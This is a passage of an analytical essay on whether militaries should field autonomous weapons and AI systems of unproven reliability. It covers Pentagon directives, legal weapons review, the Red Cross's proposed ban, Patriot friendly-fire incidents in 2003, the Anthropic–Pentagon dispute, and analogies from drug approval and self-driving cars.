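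The directive's scope is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further and proposes treating as a weapon in its own right any software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Suppose such software picks a building and a pilot bombs it after a glance at the screen. Under the 2023 definitions, a person still selected the target, so the software would probably not need senior review, even if the pilot never disagreed with it.

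The April targeting doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." If those actions included attacks on people, the systems would fall into the last row of the table above and need a review. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human remains involved in every critical operational decision.

An update may also have to specify who is responsible for a new organization's weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, with powers like those of a military service. The 2023 directive, which predates the command, makes the existing services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review.

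### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, separately requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances." The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so an army that buys a finished turret abroad has to review it too.

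More than 170 states belong to the protocol, including Russia, China, Britain and France, but the United States, Israel, India and Turkey do not. The United States still reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a service acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon. Article 36 does not prescribe a review method or require states to publish their findings, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure.

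The law of war prohibits weapons that cause needless suffering, that users cannot aim at a specific military target, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. A reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and does not have to foresee every possible misuse. Testers can fire a few hundred artillery shells on a range and measure where they land and how far the fragments fly, and the physics will be much the same near a village. But the turret's aim depends on what its software classifies as an enemy soldier, which may change with the light, local clothing or what people are carrying.

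Suppose the turret encounters 299 actors playing civilians and fires at none of them. If the encounters are independent and representative, the reviewer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the turret fires at fewer than one civilian in 100. That still allows for up to about 20 wrongful shootings if 2,000 civilians pass it during an operation. The treaty sets no rate at which the weapon becomes indiscriminate, so two careful lawyers could read the same trial record and disagree. The record also would not show how the turret would respond to people unlike the actors.

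Other rules apply to each attack. A commander must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. To judge this, the commander needs some idea of what the weapon will hit. But as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. A commander who switches the turret on at dawn might have to judge an attack that happens at noon, after a street market has opened.

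A reviewer can limit approval of the turret to certain circumstances, such as a stretch of front with no civilians. The evidence then has to cover only those circumstances, provided that commanders observe the limit. Reviewers may also have little time. A September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone weapons calls for legal reviews within 10 days of lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

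### The case for banning unpredictable weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and helps develop the law of war, thinks national reviews are not enough. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban those that target people directly and to restrict the rest. It repeated this position in November 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

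The Red Cross starts its case from the duties of the people who plan an attack. They have to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. They cannot carry out any of these duties unless they can foresee, at least roughly, what the weapon will do. The Red Cross concludes that states should rule out weapons whose effects cannot be foreseen in this way before fielding them, rather than leave each commander to discover the problem.

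If the argument is right, existing law already forbids these attacks, but a ban could still help. It would give every state's reviewers the same rule and would apply before the weapon reached a commander who was short of time.

The United States and Russia have long argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should apply it through its own procedures. A state's own reviewers can see secret test data that it would not show to foreigners. American officials add that autonomous weapons may be more accurate than the weapons soldiers use now, so a broad ban could cost civilian lives. Supporters of national review can also point out that every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, since no gunner knows exactly where a shell will land.

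The comparison between the turret and a shell is weaker than it looks. A gunner does not know exactly where the next round will fall, but testers have measured how widely the rounds scatter, so the gunner can aim far enough from a village to allow for it. Testers may not have measured anything equivalent for the turret.

The two positions therefore differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the Red Cross's ban, a state that could not predict the turret's effects well enough could not use it. Under national review, the state's own lawyers could accept the same gap in the evidence. A ban would not produce the missing evidence, though, and each state would probably still assess its own weapons unless the treaty gave outsiders access to the tests.

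### The November 2026 conference

States have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

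About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single member can block a new rule. A proposal for treaty negotiations from Brazil, Austria and five other countries failed for that reason.

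Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. A News reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October. The experts can build on the elements of a possible instrument that they agreed on before the conference, though they had not settled its legal status. But until at least 2028, a fielding authority will probably have to work with existing law and its own country's policy.

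### Who decides what is sufficient

Both Directive 3000.09 and the Red Cross's proposed ban depend on the word "sufficiently." The directive requires weapons to be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures." Its glossary explains that this means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," not eliminating the risk by never attacking. This is reasonable, since a turret that never fires is useless. But a reader still can't tell whether one wrongful shooting in 100 encounters is acceptable, or one in 10,000.

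One reason to leave a maximum failure rate out of the rules is that a gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea should not have to meet the same limit as a turret that fires at people in a town. Another is that a very strict limit might be impossible to test. Reviewers could still record the failure rate they accepted for a particular weapon and the evidence that it would stay below that rate. Others in the department could then compare the weapon's record in use with what the reviewers had expected.

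The directive takes its definition of "robust AI" from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of that plan's 64 efforts unfinished in April 2026. The office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its 10 posts as of February.

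The auditors also surveyed officials on 10 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons, so the survey does not show that the Pentagon broke its own rules. But if any of them is an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, its developers will have to settle the monitoring question before fielding.

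The three reviewers decide whether a weapon is good enough, or the service does if the weapon is exempt. The Pentagon's director of operational testing evaluates whether the weapons that office oversees were tested rigorously and realistically, but has no vote on approval. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, notes that NSPM-11 places accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than an outside regulator. The people who decide can therefore see secret evidence and understand the military need, but they belong to the organization that wants the weapon.

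The memorandum also limits the supplier's part in the decision. The White House wants no company to be able to disable a military AI system that troops depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This helps keep the turret in use identical to the one testers examined. A supplier who comes to doubt the turret's software can therefore warn the Pentagon but cannot switch it off.

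## Fielding a system whose trustworthiness is unknown

The usual argument for fielding a system before anyone can show it is trustworthy is that an enemy will not wait. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, made a version of this argument policy in a January 9 strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. He wrote that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define "alignment", which usually means that a system behaves as its developers intend.

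His instructions require the department to be able to deploy the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war" and eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, testing, certification and contracting. A new board can waive requirements not set by statute. It is unclear whether removing a blocker to testing means running tests sooner or running fewer tests.

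In a speech three days later, published by the Department of War as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Hegseth complained that the department had never accepted failure and so had never learned. He promised quick revisions in which failures would speed up learning.

The argument behind this policy has four premises:

1. Rivals are fielding AI-enabled autonomous systems.
2. Falling behind them is more dangerous than fielding systems with undiscovered faults.
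3. Developers can find and correct those faults in time.
4. Accountable officials may accept whatever risk remains.

If all four are true, the department should field the systems now. Hegseth did not put the argument this way, and his strategy covers office software as well as weapons. A commander could still use the argument to justify taking the supply truck.

### Whether rivals are ahead

Hegseth told his audience at SpaceX that the United States had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran a wartime arms race. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 similarly warns that faster warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems," according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. An army that needs a person to approve each shot could lose to one whose weapons react in a fraction of a second,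 especially when many drones attack at once.

The rest of the doctrine is more cautious. It warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds them responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. It also says that AI-enhanced decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide any. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) announces that the service has updated its targeting doctrine to match this doctrine and added requirements for reducing civilian harm.

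Neither Hegseth's memorandum nor the published parts of the doctrine include evidence of what rivals have fielded. Hegseth describes the United States as the leader in military AI and tells the department to build on that lead. He may have secret evidence that the lead is shrinking. But if the lead is as large as he suggests, the department can give up some of it to allow time for testing. A rival's decision to field a weapon also does not show that the weapon works, and it would be a mistake to copy autonomous launchers that shoot down their own side's aircraft.

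### Comparing delay with error

A defeat could kill far more people than faulty equipment does, so even a small reduction in the chance of defeat might justify many accidents. Fielding a system early also lets an army start learning from it sooner. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, has emphasized that the department has historically deployed too little AI.

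Suppose fielding an autonomous weapon a year earlier reduces the chance of losing a war by one in a thousand, and defeat would kill 50,000 people. Earlier fielding then saves 50 lives on average, and the army should accept it if faults are expected to cause fewer than 50 deaths. If the reduction is only one in 100,000, earlier fielding saves half a life on average, and even one expected death from a fault is too many. No trial can show which figure is closer to the truth, so whether delay is worse than error depends on a judgment about future wars.

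The two dangers also overlap, because a weapon that fails in combat or destroys friendly aircraft makes defeat more likely. An army that fields such a weapon early might be worse off than one that waited.

A single ranking is unlikely to suit every system in the strategy. One of its first seven projects gives AI models to about three million staff. Another develops AI agents for work that extends to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. More misalignment may be tolerable in a chatbot than in a targeting agent, because a clerk can correct a garbled travel form but nobody can undo an attack on the wrong building.

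Hegseth ordered project leaders to report every month on how fast they deploy, and he wants most future funding to depend on measures of use and mission impact. He did not order a separate count of failures. A leader who spends a month looking for faults will therefore appear slower than one who doesn't, and the reports may show no benefit from that work.

### What the Army knew about Patriot

The third premise, that developers can correct faults in time, is easier to check against history. The US Army's Patriot missile system casts doubt on it, because the Army had evidence of the relevant faults before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

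Commanders relied on Patriot in that war to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. It destroyed two aircraft only because its software had classified them as missiles.

The board judged the missile defense a substantial success. It considered eight of the nine interceptions certain and the ninth probable, and none of the missiles hurt anyone in the coalition. But the heavily automated procedures suited a large missile attack, and Iraq launched few missiles. In 30 days Patriot engaged nine of them, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 4,600 (0.02 percent) for a missile, about half of the missiles it reported would have been friendly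 aircraft.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify what it tracked. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who led an assessment of the shoot-downs, found that developers had not fully fixed the problem and that the test findings had not reached the crews' training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but it never tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board also found that the encrypted radio system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

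The Army was more careful when it first fielded Patriot in 1984. Its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that crews began using that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not react fast enough to ballistic missiles. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none of them, and the Army came to trust the automatic mode more than it should have. Hawley urged caution in 1992, by his account without success.

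### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which found that a series of safeguards had failed.

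| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Criteria for recognizing a missile | They covered missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's, and a descending Tornado matched them |
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
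| The crew's judgment | Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system |
| Air routes | Planners had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were |

The inquiry concluded that a working encrypted signal would have prevented the engagement. If the crew had delayed firing, the software would also probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The British inquiry says the crew had about a minute, but Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Razin and Alexander's view that the operators had time to recognize the mistake is much easier to defend if the British figure is right.

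After the Tornado was lost, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On April 2, a Patriot battery reported a US Navy F/A-18 as a missile, and a second battery did the same seconds later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), military investigators found that the matching reports made everyone more confident. Two reports are strong confirmation only if they are unlikely to share a mistake. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes how Patriot radars that were close together and tracking the same aircraft could create false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks", when their pulses overlapped. If that happened here, both reports came from the same fault, and the second provided almost no evidence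 that the first was correct.

The officer directing the engagement then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes that the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the pilot died. The Washington Post's account of the official summary instead describes an order to launch two missiles. If Hawley is right, the Army's new safeguard failed because readying the launchers in automatic mode caused one to fire.

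US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew that destroyed the Tornado. It concluded that they had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In separate reviews, the Defense Science Board blamed the identification system, poor sharing of information between air defenses, and procedures that left operators too little control, and an Army board thought Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft.

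### How long corrections take

The damage a fault does before developers fix it depends on how often it causes a failure, how heavily the army uses the system and how long the fix takes. Suppose a fleet of supply trucks makes 200 runs a day and a fault causes a failure once in 1,000 runs. The first failure comes after about five days on average. If the fix takes another 30 days and the trucks keep running, the army should expect about six more failures.

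A fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs takes about 50 days to appear. If new software arrives every month, the army may replace the faulty version before anyone notices the fault, and the new version may have the same fault.

Even a prompt correction can come too late. In February 1991, the Army learned from Israeli data of a timing error that built up when Patriot's software ran for many hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, about two weeks later, which is fast even by the standards Hegseth has set. Congress's auditors later reported that it arrived the day after Patriot failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers there.

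After the 2003 shoot-downs, the U.S. Army announced that changes to hardware, software and tactics had already improved Patriot. But when the Army tested new software a few years later, Hawley's team still saw attacks on friendly forces far too often, and many of the human errors from the war appeared again.

Some of this history supports Hegseth. *Machine Failing* traces the accidents largely to a slow development process in which contractors fixed the design early and got operators' feedback too late to change much. Hegseth wants feedback from operators within days and software built in modules that can be replaced quickly. That process might have produced better displays and narrower missile criteria before 2003. But the Army already had the test results and exercise reports, so faster feedback would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

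Faults in the connections between systems may be harder to fix. The Tornado's identification equipment and the Patriot battery belonged to different countries' forces, and neither crew could see what had gone wrong between the two systems. CNA (2017), an American research organization, warned that the US military has long struggled to make advanced systems work together, and that autonomous systems could make the problem worse.

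### What the Patriot case can prove

The single case of Patriot is enough to show that an army can know about a fault for years, keep using the system and lose people to that fault.

The Patriot record is much weaker evidence of how often such failures happen. Hawley counts two wrong engagements out of 11 by US units, or 18 percent. *Machine Failing* counts three out of 12, because it includes an American F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to it. Patriot destroyed about one coalition aircraft for every 20,500 coalition flights. None of these figures predicts the rate in a war with more enemy missiles or fewer friendly aircraft.

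The Tornado case does not point to a single cause either. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss of the aircraft, although other safeguards might have prevented it. Caplin (2004), then a British defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. These views are compatible because a fast automatic system is most dangerous when all the other safeguards have already failed.

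The case is better evidence against how the Army used Patriot than against fielding it at all. A critic who says the Army should have left Patriot at home would have to compare the three deaths with those that nine Iraqi missiles might have caused. The attack on Dhahran suggests that a single missile could have killed many more than three people. But the Army could, for example, have used narrower missile criteria or waited to give a battery firing authority until its communications equipment arrived.

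How an organization uses a system can matter as much as the technology. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, contrasts the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, its shipboard air defense system, and finds that organizations can use the same tools in very different ways. Aegis has had disasters too. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *Machine Failing* recounts that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. In December 2024, the USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the accident to several factors.

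People had written the criteria that Patriot's software used in 2003 to recognize missiles, so the British inquiry could examine them and conclude that they were too broad. A modern learned classifier might have no such list for investigators to read.

### Accepting a risk nobody has measured

The fourth premise relies on risk acceptance. Officials can weigh a known injury rate against a truck's benefits, but they cannot do that for a truck whose only record is thirty clean runs. That record is consistent with a failure rate of nearly one in ten, so a commander who plans 200 runs and accepts the risk must be prepared for anything from no failures to about 19. A commander who signs because the truck will probably be fine is assuming that the risk is small and has not accepted the possibility of that many failures.

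An official can still make an informed decision by limiting the worst outcome. If ten trucks each make one trip along a closed desert road, with nobody aboard or nearby, the army can lose at most ten trucks and their loads. The commander doesn't need to know the failure rate to decide whether that loss is tolerable.

Officials also need to know what the testers know. When the Army requested a conditional release of the new Patriot software, it gave what Hawley calls the usual assurances that all was well and mostly ignored the human errors and poor training that the test had exposed. An official who approved the release based on that request would have thought the risk was smaller than the testers had found.

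Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as if at war has some merit, since peacetime caution can leave an army unprepared. But if officials count wartime benefits in peacetime, they will demand too little evidence. In a war, the autonomous truck may soon save drivers from ambush, but a peacetime exercise has no ambushes to avoid, and the possible injuries to bystanders are just as real.

The premise also requires the official to be accountable. According to Hawley, after the F/A-18 loss an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had directed the engagement, but a Central Command spokeswoman told reporters that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought a reprimand would have been unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. That moves responsibility to the people who approved the software, the training and the use of automatic mode.

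Inquiries often stop before reaching those people. *Machine Failing* notes that military operators usually staff accident boards and tend to avoid examining how a system was designed. The official report on the Vincennes mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. Naming an official who accepts a risk does little for accountability if nobody reviews that decision after an accident.

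### People who did not agree to the risk

Soldiers know when they enlist that officers may order them into danger. A commander does not have the same authority over allied aircrew or civilians living beside the truck's route.

Allied governments can at least be asked for consent. British officers served in the coalition's headquarters in 2003, and Britain had agreed to the command arrangements. That is a form of consent, but it means little if the British did not know Patriot's test results. Pilots already feared flying where Patriot radars could track them, according to *Machine Failing*. If the Americans had shared the results, British planners could have pressed for flight paths that kept returning aircraft away from the batteries. The Defense Science Board later recommended such safe return corridors. Asking allies would therefore have made the system safer and respected their right to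 decide.

An army usually cannot ask civilians in a war zone for permission to use a weapon, and the law of war does not require it to. Every weapon exposes them to some risk they did not choose. An official who fields an autonomous system therefore needs a justification other than consent, and the best one is that the system would make those civilians safer.

It is sometimes plausible that an autonomous system would make fewer mistakes than soldiers, who make many. CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA concludes that requiring a person to approve each shot will not eliminate the danger to civilians. But human error does not show that a machine would do better, and one fault in shared software can cause the same mistake in every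 unit that uses it.

Suppose that, on one route, human-driven trucks kill two villagers a year and ambushes kill four drivers. If autonomous trucks would kill one villager and no drivers, both groups would be safer. If they would kill five villagers and no drivers, total deaths would fall from six to five, but the villagers would be worse off. A commander might still defend the second outcome, but would be choosing to protect soldiers by putting villagers in greater danger. When a truck's trustworthiness is unknown, the commander cannot tell which of these outcomes to expect, and a general statement that the risk is acceptable obscures this.

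### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic provides AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, and US forces used them in operations against Iran, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The report says the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over Anthropic's views that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

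The Pentagon had already issued a conflicting policy in January. Hegseth's memorandum requires the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days to start adding "any lawful use" language to AI service contracts. In his speech, he said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

That policy settles who should decide how the military uses a model, but not whether any model is reliable enough for a particular weapon. The government has a serious argument for keeping the decision, because elected leaders and military commanders answer for national defense, and a company's private rules could leave troops without a tool in an emergency. Anthropic also probably lacks the secret information about targets, tactics and backup systems needed to judge a complete weapon.

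But Anthropic knows a good deal about its models' failures, and suppliers in other industries restrict uses they consider premature, as PACCAR did with Aurora's driverless trucks. Anthropic's reliability argument is also consistent with Directive 3000.09. Under the directive's ordinary procedure, the Pentagon could not field a weapon that relies on a language model without evidence of realistic testing.

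Officials can waive the senior review, and the directive sets no minimum reliability for reviewers to apply. This would make it less convincing for the Pentagon to argue that a contractual ban is unnecessary because its own reviewers would stop an unreliable weapon.

Anthropic's two positions also need separate defenses. The claim that the technology is not ready *yet* could become false as models improve, and somebody would need to specify which test results would show that it had. If a model eventually made fewer targeting errors than soldiers do, reliability alone would favor letting it act. Anyone who still wanted a human to make the final decision would need another reason, such as the belief that a person must bear responsibility for each killing.

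Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that is true, a ban on using Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons would have restricted only what the military could do later. The April doctrine shows that the Pentagon wants to keep that option open.

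## Holding a system back until evidence improves

A fielding authority that waits can make the mistake of withholding a system that would have worked. This is a wrongful refusal, while fielding a system that turns out to be untrustworthy is a wrongful approval. For a given amount of evidence, a stricter standard reduces wrongful approvals but causes more wrongful refusals, sometimes many more. For example, the 299-run test for a failure rate below 1 in 100 rejects most trucks with a failure rate of 1 in 200.

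*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of American research workshops, describes the risks of demanding too much assurance and of demanding too little. Demanding too much may keep the public safe today but leave society without a technology it needs in a later crisis, and demanding too little puts the public at risk immediately. The report also concludes that "no good can come from autonomy without proper assurance". That goes too far, because a driverless truck that nobody has assured will still, if it happens to work, spare the people who would have driven it from an ambush.

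Wrongful refusals are harder to detect than wrongful approvals. Approving a bad truck will lead to a wreck, a victim and probably an inquiry. If the commander refuses a good truck, the drivers who die in ambushes are recorded as victims of the enemy, and nobody can say which of them would have lived. The refusal also keeps the commander from discovering the mistake, because a truck that stays in the depot never builds a record that would show it was good.

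### The argument from drug approval

Critics of drug regulation have long argued that this difference in visibility makes officials too cautious. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective. The economist Milton Friedman argued that an official who approves a harmful drug faces public blame, while one who delays a good drug faces very little, because patients who die waiting rarely know the drug could have saved them. Even a conscientious official will then tend to delay too much.

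The best-known episode in the FDA's history fits this account. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker sent better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. In 1962 Congress began requiring drugmakers to prove that their products work. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, recognition that officials who approve a good drug a year early cannot expect.

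Estimates of the harm caused by delay are less reliable than they look. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug then on sale in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975 because it had damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. Later trials found that related drugs reduce deaths after heart attacks, so Wardell was right about the type of drug, although the one he chose was dangerous.

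Regulators have to decide whether to hold a drug back before they know whether it works. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, many because they turn out to be useless or harmful. Critics of delay usually count the harm from holding back drugs that later proved to work.

Wrongful approvals can also be hard to see. In the 1980s, American doctors gave many heart-attack patients encainide or flecainide, approved drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. A randomized trial then found 63 deaths among 755 patients who took them and 26 among 743 who took a placebo. Outside the trial, each of those deaths would have looked like ordinary heart disease. Similarly, if a targeting program slightly increased civilian deaths, the increase might go unnoticed among the war's other deaths.

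The right amount of caution depends on what happens to people who go without. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat used data on the harm done by various diseases to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against that of rejecting an effective one. The FDA's usual standard allows about a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that has no effect. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated a best figure of between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

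Military officials may not share the drug regulators' bias, because soldiers and their families do complain about equipment that arrives late. In 2008 Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the US Marine Corps, argued that the Corps' delay in buying mine-resistant vehicles had led to hundreds of deaths and injuries in Iraq. But people knew that those vehicles protected their crews, so they could see the harm the delay had done. The same complaint would be harder to make about an autonomous truck if nobody knew whether it would work.

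### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

The most detailed estimate of the harm from waiting concerns self-driving cars. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road-safety agency, pointed out in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more would die "if we wait". Nidhi Kalra had already helped calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), she and her RAND colleague David Groves tried to answer Rosekind's question.

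RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, by Kalra and Groves, uses a model of road deaths to compare three policies. The most permissive lets consumers use self-driving cars once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The other two make consumers wait until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer. Nobody knew how quickly the cars would improve or people would adopt them, so the researchers compared 500 scenarios with different assumptions about introduction, adoption and improvement.

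Waiting to introduce autonomous vehicles did not reduce deaths in the long term under any of the conditions explored. At best, waiting led to about as many deaths as the more permissive policy of introducing them sooner, and at worst, it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that the permissive policy could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the short term, the permissive policy did better in "nearly all" conditions.

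Introducing autonomous cars early seems likely to save a great many lives only if it brings forward the time when most people travel in very safe cars. If 35,000 people a year would otherwise die on the roads, cars that are 10 percent safer and do 10 percent of the driving would save 350 lives a year, while cars that are 90 percent safer and do 80 percent of the driving would save 25,200. Reaching that second level of safety and use five years sooner would save about 126,000 lives.

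RAND attributes this to cars improving faster once they are on the road. If developers could learn just as much from test tracks and simulators, early introduction would save far fewer lives. It might still help if people got used to the cars sooner and software updates later made those same cars much safer.

Public reaction could have an equally large effect in the other direction. If crashes involving the early cars led governments to hold back self-driving cars for five years, the same arithmetic gives 126,000 additional deaths. The response to a 2023 accident is some evidence of how likely this is. In October of that year, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the accident, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis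 in December 2024. The backlash ended Cruise's service, but Waymo, its main competitor, kept expanding. A worse crash, or several in a row, might delay the technology more.

The comparison also assumes that the permissive regulator knows when the cars have become 10 percent safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, testers would need about 51 billion miles of driving to have an 80 percent chance of showing this from deaths alone, which would take a hundred-car fleet more than 2,300 years. RAND's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) repeats the earlier conclusion that road tests cannot prove the cars safe before release. A regulator would have to rely on weaker evidence and could be wrong. If the cars were 20 percent more dangerous than human drivers and did 10 percent of the driving, they would cause 700 extra deaths a year.

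Kalra and Groves make a strong case that near perfection is too high a standard for a car known to be somewhat safer than a human driver, but they do not show that a regulator should allow a car on the road when it may or may not be safer.

### Whether the result carries over to weapons

People die on the roads every day, so each month without a safer car means deaths it could have prevented. A new missile might sit in storage for years, and holding it back for another six months of tests does no harm if no war begins in that time. During a war, waiting may do more harm than it does with cars. The army therefore has good reason to run long tests in peacetime, although it can't know how much peacetime it has left.

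Improvements to an autonomous weapon are also less likely to last than improvements to a self-driving car, because an enemy who sees the weapon in use will look for ways to deceive it. The enemy might learn as much from early fielding as the developers do. The RAND estimates of hundreds of thousands of lives saved depend largely on cars getting steadily better, and a weapon that loses much of each gain to countermeasures would never save lives on that scale.

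Kalra and Groves could also measure both benefits and harms in deaths on American roads. A weapon, however, may protect soldiers while endangering civilians, and "10 percent better than a human" is hard to define without a good human benchmark.

The result applies best to systems that an army would use constantly, in conditions that change slowly and with outcomes it can count. The supply truck nearly fits this description when it drives on a road behind the lines. A missile defense system for a base under daily attack has some of these features, at least until the enemy changes its missiles. A weapon that an army would use a few times, against an opponent it has never fought, has almost none of them.

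### What a test is worth

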